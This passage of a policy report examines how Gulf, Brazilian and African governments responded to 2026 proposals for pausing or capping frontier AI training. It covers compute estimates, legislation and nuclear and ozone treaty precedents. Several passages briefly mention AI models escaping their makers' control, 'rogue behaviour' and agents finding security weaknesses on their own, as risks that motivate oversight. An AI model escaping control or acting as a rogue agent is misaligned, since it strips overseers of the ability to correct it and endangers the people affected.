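Data centres also run finished models for customers, and a training cap would not restrict that work. If most of the campus ran models for users in Asia, Africa and Europe, the loss might be modest. The split between training and use at the Gulf sites is not public, so the cost of a cap is hard to estimate. A moratorium that also banned the sale of frontier AI, like the one campaigners demanded on 29 September, would be far more damaging, because the chips could then run only older or smaller models.

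Gulf governments have a second financial interest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund holds one in Anthropic. A halt would probably reduce the value of those shares. Norway's wealth fund also holds AI shares, but Norway still asked for a slower pace, so such investments don't necessarily determine a government's position.

### Why the UAE and Bahrain signed the Call for Control

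The UAE and Bahrain appeared among the signatories of the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. The same day, Al Olama said at an event in Dubai that too much focus on regulation can overshadow AI's practical benefits, and that the UAE was "focused and fixated" on having an advantage in access to technology (Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026)).

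The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Call contains no pause or cap and its signatories share Al Olama's concern about access to AI. In July he told a UN meeting on AI that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

The Call's request for independent testing also suits the UAE. On 6 October Al Bannai argued that a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe, and he wanted outside reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology. In the same conversation he gave the clearest Gulf answer on slowing down, saying "Nobody is going to slow down" because "everyone is pushing ahead at full steam". This was a prediction about others, and he would not necessarily oppose a slowdown that everybody joined. His institute is also developing AgentGuard,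 software meant to block harmful actions by AI agents, so it might gain if more countries demanded safeguards. He admitted that AgentGuard would not catch every failure.

Two days later Al Olama said that the UAE will not press the brakes on AI and that its position on development is balanced, according to a headline in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). He had already warned against overregulation at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, where he blamed the Middle East's historic ban on the printing press for setting the region back. He is more willing to accept limits on weapons. On 14 October he said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*).

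Relations with Washington may also have mattered, though the evidence is only circumstantial. A country that needs American licences benefits from a reputation for handling AI safely, and the Call required nothing of it. If Abu Dhabi had thought the text would lead to a cap, it would have had good reason to stay away, as Saudi Arabia and Qatar did on the day.

Bahrain's reasons are harder to establish. Its AI industry is much smaller than the UAE's. It also signed the Paris Call, so its support for testing and reporting is better documented than the UAE's, but the search found no Bahraini statement on slowing AI.

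Bahrain and the UAE support testing and reporting, and the UAE's AI minister opposes a slower pace. Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the 2023 Bletchley Park statement, which did not mention a pause. The search for this report did not cover later remarks on a pause by Saudi or Qatari ministers, so neither country can fairly be listed as having said nothing.

### A supplier's quota and an agreed cap

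The stated aims of the Biden administration's diffusion rule included "keeping frontier training at home" and making the world's AI run on American technology. The rule was not designed to slow AI, and American companies could train models of any size, though approved companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. Dario Amodei supported the rule in January 2025. A foreign minister who remembers that might well be suspicious of his later appeal for a slower pace, much as France's finance minister was.

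An agreed cap on training runs would remove the objection to ranking countries, since the same limit would apply in California, Bengaluru and Abu Dhabi. This matters particularly for India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for its unequal terms. Participants in the April 2025 meeting asked for higher limits rather than no limits, which suggests that some influential Indians object more to the size and unfairness of a limit than to limits as such. However, none of them was asked about a worldwide cap, and they wanted more chips so that they could build more.

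A cap on each country's total computing power would be much harder to negotiate than a cap on each run, because governments would have to agree on how to divide the total. The diffusion rule's equal quotas gave India about 34 chips for every million people and the UAE about 4,500. Dividing the total by population, as participants in the Indian meeting partly suggested, would greatly favour India. At India's rate per person, the UAE would get fewer than 400 chips. India and the UAE would therefore be opponents in talks about a shared quota, even though they have the same complaint about the American one.

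The UAE has accepted restrictions in exchange for something, as when G42 gave up Chinese partners and equipment because Washington offered it chips. Under an agreed cap, Abu Dhabi would give up part of the return on its largest investment and get a safer world but no extra chips. Al Olama's remarks suggest that he would refuse today. His consent might matter less than India's, though, because American companies are to run the Abu Dhabi campus, with American chips under American licences. If Washington capped what its own developers may train at home and abroad, the cap would apply there without a treaty.

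## Brazil and African Union members: access before limits

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, opened the UN's general debate on 22 September 2026, the day after Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. He accused a handful of "tecno-oligarchs" of running a race without ethical brakes. He was complaining mostly about who controls the technology and how few rules they face, whereas that month's appeals called for slowing AI down.

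Most African governments on record worry more about depending on foreign companies, and having little computing power or influence of their own, than about a model escaping its makers' control. South Africa is the main exception; its president spoke at length about losing control of AI. In the statements found, none of these governments asked for a pause, a compute cap or a slower pace.

### Lula's speeches in 2025 and 2026

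Lula devoted one sentence of his UN speech in September 2025 to AI risk, saying that Brazil was relying on multilateral governance in line with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement (official text, *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral*, 2025). Just before that, he announced that his government had sent Congress two bills, one to promote competition in digital markets and one to attract sustainable data centres.

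Lula told delegates at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that "when a few control algorithms and digital infrastructure, it is not innovation but domination," according to Asianet Newsable's *Lula calls for global AI governance to prevent deepening inequalities* (2026). He objected that a few conglomerates take data from citizens, companies and governments without a fair return to the societies that produce it. He also warned about disinformation, autonomous weapons and the exploitation of workers, and wanted the UN to be the main forum for global rules.

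By September 2026 his tone was harsher. In a speech that the magazine Veja published in full as *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*, he said that failing to regulate AI and the large technology companies would be an unforgivable historic omission, and complained that the companies were racing ahead without regard for the UN or its scientific panel on AI. His examples came from products people already use. The news agency EFE reports, in Infobae's *Lula acusa a los "tecnoligarcas" de promover una "carrera sin frenos éticos"* (2026), that he accused the companies of leaving families to deal with algorithms alone. He also defended Pix, Brazil's public payment system, against foreign firms that he said wanted to privatise it.

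The election may have influenced his choice of examples, since he was running again, the first round was twelve days away, and Brazilian voters have more experience with social media than with frontier models. But his emphasis had been similar in New Delhi seven months earlier, so the campaign can't explain all of it.

The search found no closer Brazilian answer to the September appeals than this speech, but it did not cover foreign ministry statements, which may contain a direct reply. Brazil was on neither declaration's official list. Lula's preference for the UN could explain why he did not endorse a text that two European governments had written, although the Call itself asks UN members to explore a new institution. Brazil signed the Bletchley statement in 2023, so it does not reject joint texts about frontier risk in principle.

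### What Brazil's AI plan pays for

The Brazilian AI Plan, which the government presented in July 2024, budgets about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion at the time) for 2024 to 2028, divided approximately as follows.

| Purpose | R$ billion | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in business | 13.8 | 60% |
| Computing infrastructure and AI development | 5.8 | 25% |
| Public services | 1.8 | 8% |
| Training and skills | 1.2 | 5% |
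| Projects with immediate impact | 0.4 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.1 | Under 0.5% |

Brazil's plan is overwhelmingly a programme for spreading AI. The small share of its budget for regulation does not by itself mean that the government neglects regulation, which costs much less than supercomputers. South Korea's government wants to spend almost as much on a single frontier model in one year as Brazil's plan provides in total over its whole term.

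Part of the infrastructure money is for a supercomputer that the government hopes will rank among the world's five most powerful. At the rental price assumed for South Korea ($3 an hour for an H100), R$5.8 billion would pay for about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Brazil is unlikely to spend it that way, because researchers in many fields are supposed to share the machines.

The plan also supports a language model trained in Portuguese called SoberanIA, a pun on "soberania" (sovereignty) and "IA" (AI). A February 2026 transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, presents the model as part of Brazil's technological sovereignty. A modest Portuguese model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP could serve schools and ministries, so a worldwide cap at that level would restrict little of what Brazil is now building. A cap would hurt the government more if it reduced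 foreign investment in the data centres it wants to attract.

### A platform law ahead of an AI law

Brazil's Congress has worked on AI regulation for longer than most legislatures outside Europe. The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, and gives people rights when an AI system makes decisions about them. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose and generative models that pose "systemic risk". Before offering such a model commercially, a developer would have to document the tests it ran, the risks it found and those it could not remove.

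The Senate bill's systemic-risk duties are Brazil's nearest equivalent to frontier rules. The bill defines systemic risk by how seriously a model could affect people's rights, and sets no FLOP threshold. A regulator would have to judge each model, which avoids a threshold that goes out of date but gives developers less certainty. Like the testing request in the Call for Control, the duties would do little about accidents before release. The bill would not limit the size of model anyone could train.

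The bill has moved slowly since then. On 9 June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because deputies were still working on the text and he first wanted an agreement with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill since May 2025. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that deputies had by then attached about 40 related bills to the bill.

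Any change by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication. If the government published it in January 2027, which now looks optimistic, most duties would begin in January 2029, so a developer planning a training run in 2027 would have no reason to take them into account.

Deputies moved faster on the competition bill that Lula mentioned at the UN in 2025. The Chamber passed it by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026). The bill would let the competition authority impose special obligations on platforms that meet six criteria, including revenue of at least R$50 billion worldwide and R$5 billion in Brazil. Authorities could require a company to let customers move their data or to stop favouring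 its own products.

Brazil's government treated the digital markets bill as a priority, partly because of interference by technology companies in the 2026 elections, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (2026). The bill covers cloud computing, through which most Brazilian companies would rent AI chips, so it could make them less dependent on one American supplier. It does not address how powerful an AI model may be.

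The order of the two bills is only weak evidence that deputies care more about market power than about AI risk. The government wrote the competition bill and gave it urgent status, whereas the AI bill began in the Senate and involves a difficult dispute over paying authors and news publishers for training data. But the order of the bills matches the order in which Lula talks about the two subjects.

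Ribeiro takes the risks of frontier AI seriously. On 11 November he said that leaders of large AI companies, including American ones, were worried about accelerated development and loss of control, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He concluded that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology, and he wants rules that officials can update often. He did not suggest slowing AI down so that the law could catch up. An updatable law could eventually include stricter duties for frontier models, so his opinion, when he files it, will be a better guide to Brazil's position than the Senate text.

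### BRICS: from Rio to New Delhi

Brazil has also pursued AI diplomacy through BRICS, a group of large developing countries that has expanded from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa to include Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Under Brazil's chairmanship, the group's leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of that governance, respect for each country's own rules, wider access to the technology, cooperation on open-source models, and fair payment for protected works. They acknowledged that AI carries risks but did not call for a cap on training or a slower pace of development.

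Fourteen months later, in New Delhi, the leaders reaffirmed that statement and said AI should be safe, secure, reliable and inclusive, according to NDTV's *AI Must Not Get Out Of Control*. They met the weekend Amodei published his appeal, so their diplomats had presumably negotiated most of the declaration before then. The reported wording barely reflects that summer's attack on Hugging Face or the AI workers' letter.

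BRICS needs unanimity, which limits what it can say as a group. Its members include China, Russia and India, and Indian officials saw no reason to pause. South Africa and the UAE were the only BRICS members on the list of signatories that Finland's president published on 21 September.

### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. The strategy covers five areas: benefiting from AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating. It includes compute under capabilities, along with data, skills and internet connections, and calls for African countries to have more compute.

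The strategy's section on risk deals mostly with bias, privacy, jobs, misinformation, threats to African cultures and languages, and the use of AI in conflicts. Countries face these risks when they use AI, especially AI that companies trained elsewhere on other people's data. The strategy recommends safety standards and better governance but does not propose a pause, compute cap or compute threshold.

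At the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali in April 2025, dozens of African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It contains more about funding than the strategy does. The governments announced an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources, and promised affordable high-performance computing for African researchers and companies. Again, they endorsed safe and ethical AI but set no limit on training.

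The target is ambitious for the continent, but it is little more than half of what investors had pledged to France alone two months earlier. It also depends on money that others have yet to provide.

Both texts predate the events of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what AU members would say about a pause now. They do help explain why a pause was missing from the agenda. Governments were still trying to get enough compute to be useful, and few people were asking them about an upper limit.

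### How much computing power Africa has

Officials and industry groups often say that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. We did not trace this figure to an original count, but electricity use offers a rough check. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres in Africa used less than one kilowatt-hour per person in 2024. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population, so its data centres used less than 1.5 terawatt-hours, under 0.4% of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used worldwide.

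Much of this capacity stores files and runs websites, so the continent's share of AI chips may be smaller still. One of the largest African plans comes from Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025 it announced a data centre with Nvidia chips in South Africa, to be followed by sites in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It aimed to install about 12,000 chips over several years. If each chip is as powerful as an H100, the whole network would have 0.07% of the world's AI compute.

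Under the assumptions used for other countries, all 12,000 chips working together for 90 days would reach 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take about nine months. The chips would be spread across five countries and serve many customers, so nobody could realistically use them all for one large run. A cap at 10^26 would therefore not block any training that Africans now plan to do on them. African governments that oppose such a cap would need a different reason, such as fearing that it would delay better and cheaper models from abroad, or that the supplier countries would keep tightening it.

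### South Africa: oversight, with capacity attached

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave the fullest African response to warnings from AI companies. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he told the other leaders to listen to the developers, who were warning about advanced cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons and systems that people might be unable to control. SAnews, the South African government's news agency, quotes the passage in *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

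Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism to evaluate AI independently. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* lists several conditions he attached. Eight days after making the proposal, he signed the Call for Control. The search found no separate statement of why he signed, but most of his proposal has a counterpart in the Call.

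| Ramaphosa's proposal, 13 September | Nearest passage in the Call, 21 September |
| --- | --- |
| Independent scientific evaluation | Independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators |
| Principles of meaningful human control | AI must remain under human direction and control |
| Mandatory reporting of serious incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents |
| Stronger safeguards as capability increases | States meet when capability thresholds are crossed |
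| Investment in developing countries' own AI capacity | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation |

The main difference is in the last row. Ramaphosa wants developing countries to build their own AI while accepting oversight, whereas the Call offers them help with evaluating other people's models. iAfrica presents his demand for investment as what separates him from most advocates of frontier safety. He also supported Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem", according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach*. South Africa is therefore looking to China for development while joining mostly European governments on safety.

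Ramaphosa came close to addressing the pace of AI development when he said that human governance must advance as rapidly as AI, and that technology must never move beyond people's capacity to understand, supervise and control it. Governments can meet the first demand by working faster. If they fail to keep up, the second can be met only if developers wait, though he did not say that they should. allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Warns Artificial Intelligence Could Become Too Powerful to Control* also cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks companies should scale up AI systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. That principle would amount to a conditional halt, but it is unclear whether Ramaphosa endorsed it.

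He also compared AI with aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance, noting that all have outside oversight. Regulators can ground an aircraft or refuse to approve a drug. The mechanism he described would evaluate models, but the reports do not mention any power to stop one.

In an interview published on 22 September, South Africa's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said that technology companies themselves had called for slowing AI development because of "uncontrolled models and some rogue behaviour" (Molobela, 2026, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*). He cited their call as evidence that the world needs guardrails but did not say whether his government agreed with it. allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Urges Caution On AI Advancements, Echoing Developers* also reports the president's speech alongside the executives' appeals for a slower pace, but attributes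 only the request for evaluation to him.

In July, at a Google event in Johannesburg, the president had instead urged Africans to adopt AI services at scale and warned that those who hesitated would fall behind. The two speeches are compatible, because a country can adopt today's models quickly while asking for tighter control over the next ones. The emphasis probably changed because the July event was held by a company that sells AI services, and because the attack on Hugging Face was widely known by September.

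South Africa does not yet have a national AI policy. Its government withdrew a draft on 26 April after people found invented academic references in it, the kind of error that chatbots make. A panel under Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, is rewriting the policy, and the new draft was due to reach the cabinet in November. Until South Africa has a policy and an agency to carry it out, it will depend on the kind of international evaluators that Ramaphosa asks for.

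### Kenya and the governments that did not sign

Kenya was the only other AU member to sign the Call for Control at its launch, and President William Ruto signed in person. The research for this report did not cover his speeches from that month, so his reasons are inferred. Kenya signed the Bletchley statement and is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its membership in a testing network gives it good reason to support the Call, which promises every region access to trusted evaluation.

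Kenya also aims to become a leading African centre for AI, according to its national strategy of March 2025. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion investment in the country, including a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. The companies spoke of 100 megawatts at first and eventually a gigawatt. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its cooling and other equipment, 100 megawatts would supply about 70,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days. The plan may have changed since, but it explains why a Kenyan president could welcome the Call's testing requirements and still hesitate over a cap.

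Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call by 10 November, bringing the number of AU members on either official list to three out of 55. Nigeria is on neither list. In September its vice-president refused to give up the country's technological future to "paranoia", which suggests hostility to limits. But he did not mention a pause or a cap in that remark, and Nigeria had signed the Bletchley statement.

Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco and Rwanda were on neither list. Egypt and Ethiopia took part in the New Delhi declaration as BRICS members, and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration and hosted the Kigali summit. Morocco and the United States have led a UN group of states on AI for development. The search did not cover what these four governments said about the September appeals, so they cannot be listed as having said nothing.

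The same is true of two blocs through which many of them negotiate at the UN, the African Group and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. The search did not cover their statements in the UN's 2026 talks on AI. Their members had already accepted two resolutions in 2024, both adopted by the General Assembly without a vote. China proposed one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and more than 140 countries sponsored it.

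The other resolution, led by the United States, calls on governments and companies to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It isn't binding and covers only the use of AI, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model without going against it. Still, it is a kind of conditional halt, and neither Brazil nor any African government objected. Perhaps a stop on harmful uses is easier to support because governments can picture the people it protects.

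### The case that frontier risks reach Africa and Brazil

Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan lawyer who founded the Nairobi research group ILINA Program, disputes the idea that advanced AI is mainly a problem for rich countries. He and several colleagues made the case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care about Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI that predates the incidents of 2026. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda have also taken part in this discussion by nominating advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

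Cyberattacks are probably the easiest danger to picture. Brazilians use Pix for a large share of their payments, and many Kenyans pay for nearly everything through the mobile service M-Pesa. A single breach can do more damage when one system carries so many payments. In July 2025 thieves stole more than R$500 million through a Brazilian company that connects banks to Pix, after an employee sold them his login. The theft did not require a frontier model, but an AI agent that could find weaknesses by itself might let thieves do the same without an insider's help.

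Ramaphosa's list also includes biological weapons. If AI helped someone start a pandemic, poorer countries could expect to wait longest for vaccines. Fewer than one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated against COVID-19 at the end of 2021, a year after vaccination began in rich countries. As with India, having no frontier developer would not protect these countries from either danger.

A government that accepts the argument might ask for a cap, or for money for hospitals and computer security, which would also help against dangers unrelated to AI. Ministers with small budgets may reasonably prefer the money, particularly if they doubt that Washington or Beijing would listen to a request for a cap.

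Some researchers also think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. In a reply to the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who works in the United States, and three co-authors argued that regulators should concentrate on what companies are already doing, including exploiting workers and taking data. In 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers in Nairobi had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make its models safer.

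Sindisiwe Chikunga, South Africa's minister for women, youth and persons with disabilities, raised both concerns in April when she asked who owns the data, who benefits from a model and "who bears the cost when the model fails". Her last question applies equally to an AI agent that escapes human control and a biased hiring system.

| Government | What it said or did | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
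| Brazil | Lula asked for regulation and attacked a race without ethical brakes (22 September 2026); on neither list | Closest to supporting testing and reporting; nothing found on a slower pace |
| South Africa | Proposed independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports (13 September); signed the Call for Control | Supports testing and reporting |
| Kenya | Signed the Call for Control (21 September) | Supports testing and reporting |
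| Sierra Leone | On the Paris Call's list of 10 November | Supports testing and reporting |
| Nigeria | Vice-president rejected "paranoia" (24 September) | Leans against limits; no statement found on a pause |
| Egypt, Ethiopia | Joined the BRICS declaration in New Delhi (September) | Not placed; own statements not searched |
| Morocco, Rwanda | On neither list | Not placed; own statements not searched |

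## Would a cap freeze the gap between countries?

Governments that want access to AI before limits on it, such as Brazil's and many in the African Union, could make a serious moral case against a compute cap. Pakistan's foreign minister came near it in September 2026 when he warned of gatekeeping. Spelled out, the case has three steps:

1. The leading countries built their lead while nobody limited how much compute they could use.
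2. A cap would stop other countries from catching up in the same way.
3. So a cap would make today's inequality permanent.

American developers have never faced a legal limit on the size of a training run, while Washington has restricted Chinese developers' chip supply since 2022. This history gives countries behind the frontier a grievance, but they could ask for remedies other than unlimited training, such as money, access to models or a say in the rules. Whether a cap would stop them from catching up depends mostly on how high it is set.

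### Two countries under one cap

Suppose country A's largest training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the estimate for Grok 4, and country B's took 10^25, the European Union's threshold. A's run used 50 times as much compute. A common cap of 10^26 would limit A's next run to a fifth the size of its last one, while B could grow tenfold. If both trained at the cap, their new runs would be equal. If an agreement instead froze each country at its present level, the gap would stay at 50 to 1 while the agreement lasted.

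Country A would presumably keep its existing model, so the last column of the table compares the countries' best models, old or new. The row without a limit assumes that both countries' runs grow for two years at 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI compute.

| Rule | A's largest new run (FLOP) | B's largest new run (FLOP) | Gap between new runs | Gap between best models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
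| No limit, after two years | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Freeze at present levels | 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Common cap at 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | None | None |
| Common cap at 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None | 5 to 1 |
| Common cap at 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | None | 50 to 1 |

The objection is right about a freeze and about a low cap, even though a low cap sets the same limit for everyone. With a cap at 10^25, B could never train a model with as much compute as A had already used. The 10^24 limit that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed would have the same effect. A cap well above B's level would let B catch up, at least in part.

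The cap rows show the runs B would be allowed to do, whether or not it could afford them. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost it roughly $240 million at the rental price used earlier. If B's runs grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need about two years to reach 10^26 and nearly four to reach 10^27. Many countries have no large runs to grow from, and a cap at 10^26 would neither prevent them from catching up nor cause them to.

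Countries don't necessarily catch up without a cap either. In the first row, the ratio stays the same while the difference in FLOP grows more than tenfold. Mint's November opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* argues that no AI developer is likely to dominate forever, because rivals soon copy or overtake the leader and Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. This is a fair point about companies that can spend billions of dollars, but it is little reassurance for countries like Kenya or Belize.

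A per-run cap would also let a country with more AI chips do many more training runs. With its current share of the world's chips, the United States could in theory carry out about 340 runs of 10^26 operations at once, against 23 for Europe, so American researchers could test many more ideas. A cap on the total compute each company uses for research would narrow this difference, though a country with more companies could still use more compute overall.

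Any freeze might also be temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 workshop paper, notes that broad restrictions would forgo some of AI's benefits, so most proposals are for agreements that would eventually end. It uses a cap on training compute as its example because states can relax one simply by raising the number once they have met an agreed condition. But a country that is behind would want to know who judges whether the condition has been met, because if the leading countries do, they could raise the cap when it suits them.

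### What a training cap leaves alone

A training cap would not take away models that already exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that people can't be stopped from using models whose weights are already public, but it would limit further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP. By the usual formula, that is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens, far more text than exists online in most African languages. Even this very strict treaty would therefore let a ministry adapt an open model to local needs.

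*Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, an opinion article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes a 2024 World Bank trial of an AI tutor in Edo State, Nigeria. In six weeks, secondary school pupils advanced as much as others do in a year and a half to two years. The trial is a common example of what the poor would lose if AI development slowed, but the pupils benefited from a model that no cap now on offer would remove, which weakens the example. Without a cap, a better tutor might come later, but most Nigerian schools don't yet have the existing one.

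The effect of better algorithms is harder to predict. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would match A's existing model after about a year and a half. The gap would close faster if researchers published their methods and more slowly if companies kept them secret, as the leading ones mostly do.

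As algorithms improve, regulators would also have to lower a cap of 10^26 to about 10^25, the level where B started, within two years to keep the most capable permitted model no more capable than it is today. The draft treaty is written on the assumption that methods will improve despite its bans, and it provides for adjusting its limits. Under a falling cap, B could still reach the same ability as everyone else, but only if it had the new methods. Access to research could then matter more to B than the level of the cap.

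A cap on training also does not address who owns the chips that run finished models. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the terms "Compute North" for the few countries that host the advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent them. This gap already exists without a cap, and it could widen even if everyone complied with one.

*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October opinion article in Mint by researchers, suggests halting production of chips that can train frontier models while factories go on making chips that only run approved ones. Some of these would have a model's weights built into the hardware. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more and that states would still get the economic benefits of AI. An order like Washington's in June could not cut off service to a country that had bought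 the chips. But the country could not alter the model, and somebody else might have chosen which models to approve.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 faced the same complaint about inequality, because only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs. In return for the others' restraint, every party could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promised not to help anyone else get a weapon and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no date for it.

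Many of the states whose membership mattered most to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not join at first. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from an article on the treaty's lessons for AI, the early treaty lacked effective verification, and Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. Most of them joined in the 1990s, Brazil in 1998.

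Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, many fewer than officials feared in the 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees and pressure from both superpowers. The record on disarmament is much poorer. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, mainly through deals between Washington and Moscow. But the nine states still had 12,241 in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, and the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

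In May 2026, the 191 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of how it was working. In AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association blamed the "inaction, inattention, and intransigence" of the major powers. The failure does not prove that the broken bargain is bringing the treaty down, because Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, which this year was Iran.

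In the two-country example, the nuclear treaty corresponds to a freeze at present levels. A common cap would be more like a rule limiting every state to the same number of warheads, which nuclear powers have never accepted. The complaint about the treaty therefore applies to a freeze but not to a common cap. The treaty was to last 25 years, but in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely, while disarmament still had no deadline. Countries that are behind therefore have reason to want any AI limit to include the conditions for ending it from the start.

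Sharing the peaceful uses is also harder with AI than with nuclear technology. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, and a weapon needs far more. Inspectors can measure the difference, although a state can approach weapons grade while calling its programme civilian, as Iran has. A general-purpose AI model that writes software for a hospital may also be able to hack into a hospital's systems. A government that shared its best model with every member of a treaty would share both abilities.

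### Extra time and money in the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had made most of them, while poorer ones were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The parties gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals per person ten more years to comply. Rich countries stopped making and using the main group, CFCs, in 1996 apart from a few exempt uses, and developing countries did so in 2010.

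Extra time alone was not enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* notes that developing and developed countries have equal numbers of representatives in running the fund. The parties also wrote into the treaty that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on whether the promised money and technology arrived. A donor that stopped paying would therefore have damaged the ozone layer above its own territory.

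The treaty has worked better than almost any other environmental agreement. Countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* credits the fund, trade sanctions against countries that did not comply, and a split within the industry. Some large American firms were already patenting substitutes and stood to profit if the whole world had to switch.

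Even so, donors now pay less than experts say countries need. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's technical panel estimated a need of $1.2 to 1.7 billion, according to an Ozone Secretariat document. On 7 November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, 41% to 58% of the estimated need, the Ozone Secretariat announced. Only $360 million of this was new money and the rest was carried over from earlier years, so slow spending helps explain the low figure, as does donors' reluctance.

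The ozone precedent differs from AI because refrigerators work with other chemicals, whereas nobody has yet built a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does. Giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply also did limited harm, because they used so little of the restricted chemicals. With AI, one model trained above the cap might be enough to cause a disaster, and an exemption for poorer countries would invite developers to move their largest runs there. A common cap set well above most countries' current level gives them room to grow without an exemption.

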